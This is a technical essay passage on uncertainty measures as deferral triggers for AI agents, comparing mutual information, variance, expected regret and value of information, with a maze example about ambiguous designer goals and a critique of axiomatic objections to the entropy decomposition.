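Mutual information and expected disagreement are the right triggers for deferral in a model that reports probabilities, such as a weather forecaster. An agent that has to choose between actions, such as turning left or right, needs the measure in the last row of the table.

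### A simulation with known answers

Franc and Paplham illustrated the theorem with simulated data. In each trial they drew a random cubic curve and generated noisy training points from it. The noise variance increased from about 1.5 at $x = -2$ to about 4.1 at $x = 2$. They compared three scores for deferral: epistemic variance, total variance, and the expected loss calculated from a single best-fitting curve, which reflects only the noise. They measured the average regret on the inputs the model answered, across all thresholds, and averaged the results over 3,000 trials.

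Epistemic variance gave the lowest regret for every size of training set. With few training points, total variance did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was about the curve. With more points, uncertainty about the curve shrank but the noise stayed the same, so the total-variance rule increasingly rejected inputs just because they were noisy.

The theorem already implied that epistemic variance would do best, because Franc and Paplham scored the rules by regret and gave the model the same prior and noise level that generated the data. The simulation shows when the choice of score matters, but it doesn't test the rule with the approximate posteriors that large networks need, which Franc and Paplham leave to future work.

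### When mutual information defers in the wrong maze

In two more mazes, each hypothesis has a weight of 50%. In the first, thick fog hides almost everything, and left has a 55% chance of being correct under "reach the green exit" and a 45% chance under "go right". In the second, the left-hand corridor leads to the green exit but probably bends right further on. Left has a 99% chance of being correct under "reach the green exit" and a 60% chance under "go right".

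| Maze | Chance that left is correct under each hypothesis | Weights | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of $p$ | Zero-one regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 55%, 45% | 50/50 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Bending corridor | 99%, 60% | 50/50 | 0.21 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Foggy maze | 65%, 35% | 50/50 | 0.066 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| Exit on the left | 100%, 0% | 99/1 | 0.081 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

In the thick fog, the better turn depends on which hypothesis is true, and learning the goal would raise the agent's chance of success from 50% to 55%. In the bending corridor, left is better under both hypotheses, so the agent would go left whatever it learned about the goal. But mutual information is almost 30 times higher in the corridor. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the agent asks a useless question in the corridor and guesses in the fog. Any threshold low enough to make it ask in the fog would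 also make it ask in the corridor. Variance and expected disagreement also wrongly rank the corridor above the fog.

Of the other two cases, variance, unlike mutual information, correctly ranks the foggy maze above the 99/1 conflict. The agent would gain 0.15 from asking in the maze but only 0.01 in the conflict.

Mutual information is high in the bending corridor because 60% and 99% are very different forecasts, even though both lead to the same turn. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, point out that zero-one regret is zero whenever every hypothesis has the same most probable label as the averaged prediction, however much the hypotheses differ in confidence. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, likewise argue that entropy-based and variance-based measures differ because they come from different loss functions.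 Their derivation requires a strictly proper loss, which is one you can minimize in expectation only by reporting your true beliefs. This excludes zero-one loss, which gives reports of 60% and 99% the same score.

Zero-one regret is appropriate only if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that in both mazes, wrongly going left has a loss of 10, because there may be a pit, and wrongly going right has a loss of 1. The agent should then go left only if left has more than about a 91% chance of being correct. In the bending corridor, left is now better under one hypothesis and right under the other, so the expected regret rises from 0 to 0.445. In the thick fog, right is better under both, so the regret falls to 0. Mutual information hasn't changed, but it now ranks the two mazes correctly.

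There is still a case for mutual information if the designer doesn't know which decision the prediction will be used for. If losses range from 0 to $L$ and $I$ is the mutual information in nats, then

$$R \le L\sqrt{I/2}$$

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the probabilities two distributions give to any event differ by at most the square root of half their divergence. The bound is almost exact in the thick fog, where it is 0.05004 and the actual regret is 0.05. Low mutual information therefore guarantees low regret for every decision with losses in that range. But high mutual information doesn't imply high regret, because with two labels it can reach 0.32 bits while all the hypotheses still favour the same label.

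Keeping the guarantee also requires a lower threshold as the stakes rise. If asking has a loss of 0.2 and the worst mistake has a loss of 1, an agent with a threshold of 0.115 bits will ask in every case where the regret exceeds the loss from asking. If the worst mistake has a loss of 10, the threshold has to be a hundred times lower, and the agent will ask many more unnecessary questions.

### When total uncertainty is the better trigger

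The theorem compares the model with someone whose only additional knowledge is which hypothesis is true. Often that isn't the relevant comparison.

Sometimes nobody takes over when the model declines to answer, and the designer only wants few mistakes among the answers it gives. A wrong answer then does the same harm whether it comes from noise or from ignorance. Hofman and colleagues prove that the model should then rank inputs by total uncertainty, computed with the loss function used to judge its answers. Their criterion is the average loss on the accepted inputs, averaged again over every possible number of acceptances. The first input accepted counts in all of these averages and the last counts in only one, so the inputs with the lowest expected loss should come first. Researchers often use this test to compare epistemic measures, but Hofman and colleagues call this questionable because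 those measures aren't designed for it.

A designer may also want to limit both the average loss and the average regret on answered inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the rule with the highest coverage under both limits is a threshold on

$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E$$

where $A$ is the true aleatoric part of the expected loss, $E$ is the true regret, and $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the rule ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and at 1 it uses regret alone.

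In many datasets the two extremes rank inputs almost identically. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods for estimating uncertainty on images that several people had labelled, treating the spread of human labels as the true probabilities. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image, methods that did well at reducing total loss nearly always did well at reducing regret too, with a rank correlation of 0.96. On Treeversity#6, a set of plant images, the correlation was only 0.25 when the networks had learned from the full spread of human labels, and regret made up only 23% of the remaining loss. As in the cubic-curve simulation, the choice of trigger matters most once a model has learned most of what it can and the remaining errors are mainly noise.

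### The value of the human's answer

The benefit of deferring to a human depends on what that human knows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule of deferring when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's expected loss plus the cost of the query. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the same point about ambiguous labels, which justify deferral only where the expert handles them better than the model does.

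In the earlier example of 1,000 mazes, with the same losses, the regret trigger makes the model ask only in the 50 mazes with the exit on the left. The total-uncertainty trigger makes it ask in those and in the 100 mazes with two doors.

| What the human knows | Never ask | Regret trigger | Total-uncertainty trigger | Ask only where the human knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 75 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
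| The goal and which door is locked | 75 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Which door is locked | 75 | 85 | 55 | 45 |
| Neither | 75 | 85 | 105 | 75 |

The regret trigger is the best policy only if the human knows the goal and can't see the lock. If the human can see the lock but has never been told what the designers wanted, the regret trigger is worse than never asking.

The last column applies a standard idea from decision theory, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when a language-model agent should question its user. Let $V(b)$ be the expected utility of the best action given beliefs $b$, and let $b_r$ be the agent's beliefs after hearing the reply $r$. The value of a question is

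$$\mathrm{VoI} = \sum_r P(r)\,V(b_r) - V(b)$$

and the agent asks if this exceeds the cost of the question. Expected regret is the special case in which the human always identifies the true hypothesis. It is therefore the most that any answer can be worth if the answer tells the agent only about the hypothesis. An answer that also reveals something about the outcome itself, such as which door is locked, can be worth more.

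An unreliable answer is worth less. Suppose the human in the left-exit maze names the right goal 80% of the time. With weights of 50/50, asking raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3, while the expected regret is 0.5. With a weight of 90% on "reach the green exit", the regret is 0.1 but the answer is worth nothing, because even if the human says "go right", the weight on that hypothesis rises only from 10% to 31% and the agent still goes left. An agent that had to obey the answer would succeed 80% of the time instead of 90%. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) therefore separates the decision to consult an expert from the decision to adopt the expert's answer.

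This makes the rule depend on the agent's own estimates. If the 90% is wrong, or the human is more reliable than the agent assumes, the agent will not ask when it should. A safety designer may prefer to set the human's reliability by hand, or to require obedience and accept some loss of accuracy.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the necessary probabilities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without tuning, their rule for when to ask a question matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In guessing games played with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs would not expect to lose by following this rule, so the model must have overestimated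 the value of the answers.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) evaluates the quality of agents' questions without relying on the agents' own estimates. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, hides some facts that only a human operator knows, and a solver calculates the regret that could result from leaving each one unknown. The benchmark also includes control facts that don't affect the best plan, so an agent gains nothing by asking about them.

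The price of a question can also vary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) splits it into a fee for submitting the question, a fee for the human's answer and a penalty for waiting. If the submission fee is low, the agent should ask at once and keep looking for the answer while it waits. The agent can also learn by acting, because the user may correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares asking now with acting and being corrected later. This comparison favours acting when mistakes are easy to undo, and asking before any irreversible step.

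Some questions are requests for permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) keeps a separate record of what the user has authorised. The user's answer can change that record even if it tells the agent nothing new about the task. An agent that is certain what its user wants may still need to ask before spending the user's money, and no measure of disagreement among its hypotheses will trigger that question.

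## What do the axiomatic critiques of the entropy decomposition show?

Franc and Paplham's theorem derives a measure from what the agent loses by being wrong. Another approach is to list properties, called axioms, that any sensible measure of uncertainty should have, and reject measures that lack them. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, applied this test to the entropy decomposition and concluded that mutual information is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. Some of their objections are sound, but one is a mathematical mistake, and two of their axioms contradict each other.

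### The six axioms

The axioms concern the second-order distribution $Q$, which gives the posterior weight of each possible prediction for one input. With two labels, a prediction is a single number $p$, the probability of the first label, so $Q$ is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues write TU, AU and EU for the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that a measure assigns to $Q$. They propose these axioms:

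- A0: $\mathrm{TU}(Q)$, $\mathrm{AU}(Q)$ and $\mathrm{EU}(Q)$ are never negative.
- A1: $\mathrm{EU}(Q) = 0$ if $Q$ puts all its weight on one prediction.
- A2: EU and TU are at their maximum when $Q$ is uniform, so that every possible prediction is equally plausible.
- A3: If $Q'$ is a mean-preserving spread of $Q$, then $\mathrm{EU}(Q') \ge \mathrm{EU}(Q)$ in the weak version and $\mathrm{EU}(Q') > \mathrm{EU}(Q)$ in the strict version. The same holds for TU.
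- A4: If $Q'$ is $Q$ shifted towards equal probabilities for all labels, with its shape unchanged, then $\mathrm{AU}(Q') \ge \mathrm{AU}(Q)$, or $>$ in the strict version. The same holds for TU.
- A5: If $Q'$ is $Q$ shifted in any direction, with its shape unchanged, then $\mathrm{EU}(Q') = \mathrm{EU}(Q)$.

A mean-preserving spread adds a random amount $z$ to each prediction, with an average of zero whatever the prediction was:

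$$p' = p + z, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z \mid p] = 0$$

For example, a hypothesis that predicts 50% could split into two hypotheses, each with half its weight, that predict 40% and 60%. The averaged prediction stays the same, but disagreement increases.

Mutual information satisfies A0 and A1. A4 doesn't apply to it, but average entropy, the aleatoric part of the decomposition, can violate A4 when the predictions are lopsided. If 80% of the weight is on $p = 0.33$ and 20% is on $p = 0.93$, raising both probabilities by 0.05 moves the mean from 45% to 50% but lowers the average entropy from 0.805 to 0.795 bits. This violation matters only for a deferral rule that uses the aleatoric part. The main disputes are about A2, A3, A5 and whether the two parts should sum to the total uncertainty.

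### Ignorance scores lower than conflict

Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar kind of maze and has no idea how likely left is to be correct, so it treats every value of this probability $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The averaged prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the average entropy of the individual predictions is 0.72 bits, so mutual information is 0.28 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit in the left-exit maze with even weights, where one hypothesis is certain of left and the other is certain of right.

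This violates A2. Wimmer and colleagues find the order counter-intuitive because the agent in the left-exit maze knows that the outcome isn't random, while the agent in the unfamiliar maze doesn't. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

The violation has a practical consequence for a designer who sets the threshold as a fraction of the maximum. An agent that defers above half the maximum, 0.5 bits, will ask in the left-exit maze and never ask in the unfamiliar one. More labels make the problem worse. If $Q$ is uniform over all possible predictions for $K$ labels, mutual information in nats is

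$$\ln K - \Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

When all probability distributions over the $K$ labels are considered equally likely, the mutual information never exceeds 0.61 bits, however many labels there are, while its maximum possible value grows as $\log_2 K$. With ten labels, it is 0.54 bits out of a possible 3.32. A threshold of 1 bit, less than a third of that maximum, would therefore never trigger deferral in this case.

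### The mistaken claim about A3

Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information violates A3. This would be the most serious flaw on the list for a trigger, because the score could fall while the hypotheses moved further apart around the same average. A model that had been deferring might then start to act because its hypotheses disagreed more.

The claim is false under their own definition of a mean-preserving spread. Entropy is concave, and Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Applied to the spread of a single prediction $p$, this gives

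$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(p') \mid p\big] \le H\big(\mathbb{E}[p' \mid p]\big) = H(p)$$

Averaging over $Q$ shows that a spread can't raise the average entropy of the hypotheses. The averaged prediction $\mu$ hasn't moved, so

$$I(Q') = H(\mu) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p')\big] \ge H(\mu) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big] = I(Q)$$

Entropy is strictly concave, so the inequality is strict whenever the spread changes some of the predictions. Mutual information therefore satisfies both versions of A3.

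The supposed counterexample starts with half the weight on $p = 0.45$ and half on $p = 0.95$, and ends with the uniform distribution. The mean moves from 0.70 to 0.50, so this isn't a mean-preserving spread. Mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits rather than falling.

Four of the five original authors have since corrected the claim. In a footnote in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) write that it "seems to be incorrect", and they prove the weak version of A3 with Jensen's inequality. In a follow-up, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) prove the strict version for a measure that sums a separate mutual information term for each label.

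The mistake still appears in the literature. Toure and Stephens cite it as a difference between exact mutual information and their approximation, which they prove satisfies A3. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, give three reasons for preferring variance to mutual information: mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance, isn't monotone under mean-preserving spreads, and changes when the distribution shifts. Only the third reason distinguishes the two measures, because the first applies equally to variance and the second is wrong.

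Wimmer and colleagues are right that total entropy violates the strict version of A3, because it depends only on the averaged prediction, which a mean-preserving spread doesn't change. This is also why a total-entropy trigger gives the same score to the left-exit maze and the two-door maze. That is a flaw if total uncertainty is supposed to describe the agent's state of knowledge, but it is correct if total uncertainty is supposed to describe how often the agent's best guess will be wrong.

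### Why A2 and A3 conflict

The uniform distribution can be turned into the even split between certain opposites by a mean-preserving spread. Draw $p$ from the uniform distribution. Then replace it with 1 with probability $p$, and with 0 otherwise. The average of the new value is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

so the change satisfies the definition. The new value is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which is the left-exit maze with even weights.

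The strict version of A3 therefore requires the even split to have higher epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, while A2 requires the uniform distribution to have the highest, so no measure can satisfy both. The weak version of A3 is compatible with A2, but only if the measure gives the same score to the two distributions and to every distribution that lies between them in a chain of spreads. A trigger based on such a measure could not distinguish complete ignorance (the uniform distribution) from flat contradiction (the even split).

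Variance fails A2 for the same reason. It is 1/12 (0.083) for the uniform distribution and 1/4 for the even split, so uniform ignorance scores 33% of the maximum, only slightly better than the 28% for mutual information. Variance does worse with more labels. Summed over $K$ labels, the variance under uniform ignorance is $1/(K+1)$ of the maximum, which is 9% for ten labels, compared with 16% for mutual information.

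Given the conflict, A2 is the easier axiom to give up. Sale and colleagues themselves call it hard to satisfy and controversial. It assumes that a uniform distribution over $p$ represents complete ignorance, but statisticians have also used other distributions to represent it. Jeffreys's prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, and its mutual information is 0.44 bits. Haldane's prior is the limit of a family of distributions that concentrate at 0 and 1, and their mutual information approaches 1 bit. If Haldane's prior represents ignorance, the even split is close to ignorance.

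Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty. A uniform $Q$ could describe an agent that knows nothing about $p$, or one that has learned from long experience that every value of $p$ occurs equally often. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, argue more generally that a single probability distribution can't distinguish indifference from ignorance. They represent an agent's beliefs by a lower and an upper probability for each event and measure epistemic uncertainty by the gap between them. If they are right, no function of $Q$ can truly measure ignorance, and it is unfair to criticize only mutual information for this failure.

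### Shifting the predictions

Mutual information violates A5. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.7 with one between 0.45 and 0.85. They argue that the agent is equally well informed in both cases because both distributions cover a range of 0.4, but they report mutual information of 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second.

The second figure is too high. Integrating the entropy over each range gives mutual information of 0.039 and 0.043 bits, a small difference. The difference grows as the distribution moves closer to 0 or 1, and for predictions between 0 and 0.4, mutual information is 0.068 bits. The variance is 0.0133 in all three cases.

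This means that a single mutual information threshold allows different amounts of disagreement at different average predictions. With a threshold of 0.05 bits and two equally weighted hypotheses whose predictions average 50%, the model defers once the predictions are further apart than about 37% and 63%. If they average 10%, it defers once they are further apart than about 2.5% and 17.5%. A variance trigger allows the same gap at both averages.

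Whether that is a fault depends on the stakes. Toure and Stephens argue that A5 is the wrong requirement for rare but dangerous labels, and that violating it keeps their measure from vanishing as a label becomes rare. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses give a disaster probabilities of 0% and 2% in one case, and 49% and 51% in another. The variance is 0.0001 in both cases, but mutual information is about 35 times higher in the first.

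Suppose going ahead has a loss of 100 in a disaster and stopping always has a loss of 1. If two equally likely hypotheses put the chance of disaster at 0% and 2%, the agent should go ahead under the first and stop under the second, so learning which is true would save it 0.5 on average. If they put the chance at 49% and 51%, it should stop either way, and learning which is true would save nothing. If both mistakes had equal losses, only the disagreement between 49% and 51% would affect the decision, and extra sensitivity near zero would only produce useless questions.

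### The objection to adding the parts

The last objection is to additivity. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a learner that has seen no data should have maximal total and epistemic uncertainty. If the two share a scale and a maximum, and $\mathrm{TU} = \mathrm{AU} + \mathrm{EU}$, then AU must be zero. But the outcome may well be noisy, in which case AU should be positive. They conclude that ideal measures can't be additive, and suggest either treating the difference between TU and EU as a lower bound on the true noise or allowing the parts to have different scales.

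The argument is valid, but its premise that epistemic uncertainty starts at its maximum restates A2, and without A2 there is no reason to reject additivity. For a uniform $Q$, mutual information is only 0.28 bits, which leaves 0.72 bits for the aleatoric part, so the two add up to the total of 1 bit.

The critiques are right that the 0.72 bits are an average over the values of $p$ the agent thinks possible, not a measurement of the noise in the maze. The actual noise is zero if the true $p$ is 1 and a full bit if it is 0.5, so the average can be too high or too low. It will also change as the agent learns, even though the noise in the maze stays the same.

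Sale and colleagues defend additivity by defining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as losses. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of someone who knows the true $p$. Epistemic uncertainty is the total expected loss minus that loss, which is Franc and Paplham's expected regret, so the two parts add up to the total by definition.

This dispute affects a rule that compares the two parts, but not a trigger that uses mutual information alone. Suppose the agent asks for help only when epistemic uncertainty exceeds aleatoric uncertainty. In the unfamiliar maze, the decomposition gives 0.28 for epistemic and 0.72 for aleatoric uncertainty, so the agent will treat its own ignorance as noise and pick a direction without asking.

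In the same paper, Wimmer and colleagues found that the split was also unreliable in trained networks. They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scaled both uncertainties to run from 0 to 1. With 1% of the training data, average aleatoric uncertainty was 0.71 and epistemic uncertainty was 0.23. With all the data, they were 0.05 and 0.07. Aleatoric uncertainty should have stayed roughly constant, but it fell because most of the uncertainty caused by limited data had been counted as aleatoric.

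The method of approximating the posterior also made a large difference. On images of handwritten digits shrunk to 5% of their resolution, an ensemble put almost all the uncertainty in the aleatoric part (0.76, against 0.006 for epistemic). A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around one trained network's parameters, split it into parts of 0.38 and 0.47. Both methods used the same formulas, so the choice of measure can't explain the difference.

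### Replacements chosen by axiom

Sale and colleagues proposed replacing mutual information with variance summed over the labels. In the 2024 paper they prove that variance satisfies A0, A1, A4, A5 and the strict version of A3 for epistemic uncertainty. They also add two axioms, which it satisfies. One is that aleatoric uncertainty is zero if every hypothesis is certain of its label. The other is that dividing the labels into two groups can't make the total across the groups smaller than the original uncertainty.

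Variance's better record on the axioms made little difference in the tests. On CIFAR-10, rejecting uncertain images improved the accuracy of an ensemble of five networks at almost the same rate whichever measure was used. In a second test, an unfamiliar image was supposed to get a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. For networks trained on pictures of clothing and shown handwritten digits, this happened 88.2% of the time with variance and 89.5% with mutual information. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, the figures were 76.1% and 76.0%.

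In the 2023 paper, a designer can also give some labels more weight than others, for instance if mistakes about one disease are especially harmful. The measure then violates A4, because aleatoric uncertainty is no longer greatest when all labels are equally probable. With three labels, one of which has four times the weight of each of the others, it is greatest when the heavy label has a probability of 44% and the others have 28% each. Sale and colleagues describe this as a feature rather than a deficiency.

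Bülte and colleagues (2025) adapted the axioms to numerical outcomes and used them to assess entropy and variance. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, which violates A0. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has an entropy of −3.3 bits. Entropy also changes with the unit of measurement, so a threshold on total entropy that works for metres will be wrong for kilometres. Mutual information is never negative, and because it is a difference between two such entropies, the effect of the unit cancels.

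Neither entropy nor variance satisfies the strict version of A3 in this setting. Epistemic variance fails because it depends only on the hypotheses' mean predictions.

Goring and colleagues also object that the analysis by Bülte and colleagues is circular. It uses variance to define when one distribution is more uncertain than another, which nearly guarantees that variance-based measures will pass. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) avoids this problem by deriving measures for numerical outcomes from loss functions.

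Goring and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the volume of the highest-density region of the model's beliefs, which is the smallest region that contains a given share of the probability, such as 90%. This measure satisfies all their modified axioms, including versions of A3 and A5. In simulations where the task was to predict the most probable value, a version averaged over all shares outperformed variance and entropy. They calculated the scores in those simulations from the true distribution, which a deployed model doesn't have.

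The measure was designed for numerical outcomes, but applying it to the agent's beliefs about $p$ shows how it would behave as a trigger. If every $p$ is equally plausible, the 90% region has a length of 0.9, the highest possible. If half of the weight is between 0 and 0.01 and half is between 0.99 and 1, which is almost the left-exit maze, the length is only 0.018. The measure then indicates near-certainty, even though the two halves almost completely contradict each other. Mutual information is 0.96 bits in this case, close to its maximum of 1.

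Goring and colleagues define spreading differently, which avoids the conflict between A2 and A3. In their definition, a distribution spreads when probability moves from where it is dense to where it is sparse, so two narrow peaks are less spread out than the uniform distribution, however far apart they are. This definition suits a measure of how many possibilities remain, but an agent that used it to detect conflicting goals would miss the sharpest conflicts.

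### Testing the axioms against decisions

Alamri and colleagues argue that uncertainty measures don't need axioms, because the choice of loss function determines them. They imagine scoring the true probabilities against outcomes drawn from the model's own hypotheses. The expected loss splits into three parts: the distance between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities, the spread of the hypotheses around their average, and the average noise within each hypothesis. The second part is the epistemic measure for the chosen loss. The first part can't be calculated from the model, even with axioms about $Q$, and it can be large even when all the hypotheses agree.

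The same approach explains which axioms a trigger should satisfy. Let $L(p)$ be the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve when the probability is $p$. The expected regret is $L(\mu) - \mathbb{E}[L(p)]$. Each action's expected loss is linear in $p$, and $L$ is concave because it is the minimum of these linear functions. The Jensen argument therefore works for every loss function, so every expected regret satisfies the weak version of A3. Expected regret is also never higher for the uniform distribution than for the even split.

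A5 is different. Put equal weight on two predictions, $d$ above and $d$ below the mean. The expected regret is

$$L(\mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\mu + d) + L(\mu - d)\big]$$

A5 requires this to be the same for every $\mu$, which is possible only if $L$ is quadratic. Log loss and zero-one loss aren't quadratic, so requiring A5 implicitly assumes squared loss.

The table applies four measures to the distributions that Wimmer and colleagues discuss. The last column is the length of the 90% highest-density region.

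| Beliefs about $p$ | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Zero-one regret | 90% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Even split between 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.50 | close to 0 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.36 |

An agent that has to turn left or right would gain 0.10 from knowing the true $p$ in the third row but only 0.006 in the fourth, where left is the better choice for most values of $p$. Variance and the highest-density region satisfy A5, so they give both rows the same score. Mutual information violates A5 by scoring the fourth row higher, even though knowing $p$ helps the agent less there. The gain from knowing $p$ is the measure that fits this decision, and it violates A5 far more than mutual information does.

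In the first two rows, the agent's chance of success without help is 50%. Knowing the true $p$ would raise it to 75% in the unfamiliar maze and to 100% in the left-exit maze. So the ranking that Wimmer and colleagues object to is the right one for this agent, if whoever it asks knows the answer. Mutual information is a flawed measure of ignorance because it measures conflict between hypotheses instead, but that can make it useful as a trigger meant to catch such conflict.

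A lower score also doesn't necessarily stop the agent from asking. If asking has a loss of 0.2 and a wrong turn has a loss of 1, the regret exceeds the loss from asking in both mazes. With these losses, a threshold of 0.115 bits guarantees that the agent asks whenever the regret exceeds the loss from asking, so it would ask in both. The agent would fail to ask in the unfamiliar maze only if the designer had based the threshold on the maximum possible score instead of on the losses.

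## Would more training data settle the disagreement?

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe it as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call it the reducible part of the total. On this definition, high mutual information means the model needs more training. But the agent in the left-exit maze could train on any number of ordinary mazes without learning which goal is right, because both goals fit all of them equally well.

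### Young's two-region construction

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds a proof on a case like this. Inputs come from two regions, but all the training data come from the first, where every label is a fair coin flip. The model has to predict a label in the second. A hidden bit $J$, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the labels in the second region and has no effect on those in the first.

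In the maze example, $J$ is the designers' goal. The training mazes all have two doors and an exit on the right, and each label records whether the upper door was open. The new maze has its exit on the left, and its label $Y_\star$ records whether left was correct.

Any particular record $D_n$ of $n$ training labels has probability $2^{-n}$ under both goals, so it is independent of $J$. Since $J$ determines $Y_\star$, the record is also independent of the pair $(J, Y_\star)$. The mutual information is therefore the same as with no data at all:

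$$I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n) = I(J; Y_\star) = H(J) = \log 2$$

This is 1 bit for every $n$. The aleatoric part, $H(Y_\star \mid J)$, is zero. If the agent now sees the label $Z$ of one other left-exit maze, it knows $J$ and therefore $Y_\star$, so

$$I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n, Z) = 0$$

A million more two-door mazes would leave the score at 1 bit, and a single left-exit maze would reduce it to zero.

### Two definitions that conflict

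Young's inconsistency theorem follows directly. No way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy both of these definitions:

- Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

Under the first definition, the whole bit of uncertainty in the construction is epistemic. Under the second, none of it is, so it would all have to be aleatoric. But the aleatoric part is zero, and it would be odd to call uncertainty irreducible when one observation removes it.

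Young's solution is to treat reducibility as a relation between an uncertainty and a source of data. An acquisition class $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of permitted ways to collect data, and $\mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\mathcal{A}}$ is the lowest expected mutual information that those ways can reach. If $\rho$ is unlimited further draws from the training distribution and $\mathcal{A}'$ is a wider class, mutual information has two parts. More training data can remove the first, $\mathrm{EU}(n) - \mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\rho}$, but only the wider class can remove the second, $\mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\rho} - \mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\mathcal{A}'}$. Aleatoric uncertainty is a third kind of uncertainty.

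| Kind of uncertainty | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Which door a lock of known bias has left open | No data about the hypotheses |
| Sample-reducible | How the lock is biased | More two-door mazes |
| Mechanism-reducible | Which goal the designers had in mind | A maze with the exit on the left |

### How quickly data from elsewhere helps

One label is enough only if the labels in the second region are free of noise. Suppose instead that each label there matches the goal with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. With no labels from that region, mutual information is $\log 2 - h(\varepsilon)$, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $\varepsilon$. Young proves that after $k$ labels from the region, the expected mutual information in nats satisfies

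$$\frac{\log 2 - h(\varepsilon)}{2}\, r^{2k} \;\le\; \mathrm{EU}_k \;\le\; r^k, \qquad r = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Here $r$ measures how much the two goals' predictions overlap. It is 0 if the labels always reveal the goal and 1 if they are pure noise. With 10% noise, $r$ is 0.6, and the score starts at 0.53 bits. The exact average score is 0.21 bits after one label, 0.12 after two and 0.06 after three. Labels from two-door mazes still have no effect.

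Real training sets often contain a few unusual cases. If one training maze in 1,000 has its exit on the left and the labels are noise-free, the chance that $n$ mazes include none of these is $0.999^n$. This is also the expected mutual information in bits, which is 0.90 after 100 mazes, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.007 after 5,000. So the textbook definition is correct in the limit if the training distribution includes any left-exit mazes. But Young shows that the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the rare cases' share of the data, so a model trained on a fixed number of examples may learn almost nothing about a rare region.

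### Why ordinary data can raise the score

Young also derives how much any observation $Z$ is worth. The chain rule for mutual information splits what $Y_\star$ and $Z$ together reveal about $J$ in two ways:

$$I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n) + I(J; Z \mid Y_\star, D_n) = I(J; Z \mid D_n) + I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n, Z)$$

Rearranging gives the expected fall in the score:

$$I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n) - I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n, Z) = I(J; Z \mid D_n) - I(J; Z \mid Y_\star, D_n)$$

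The first term on the right is the information $Z$ gives about the goal. The second is the information it would give if we already knew the answer in the new maze. For ordinary training data the first term is zero, so on average the score can't fall, and it rises if the second term is positive.

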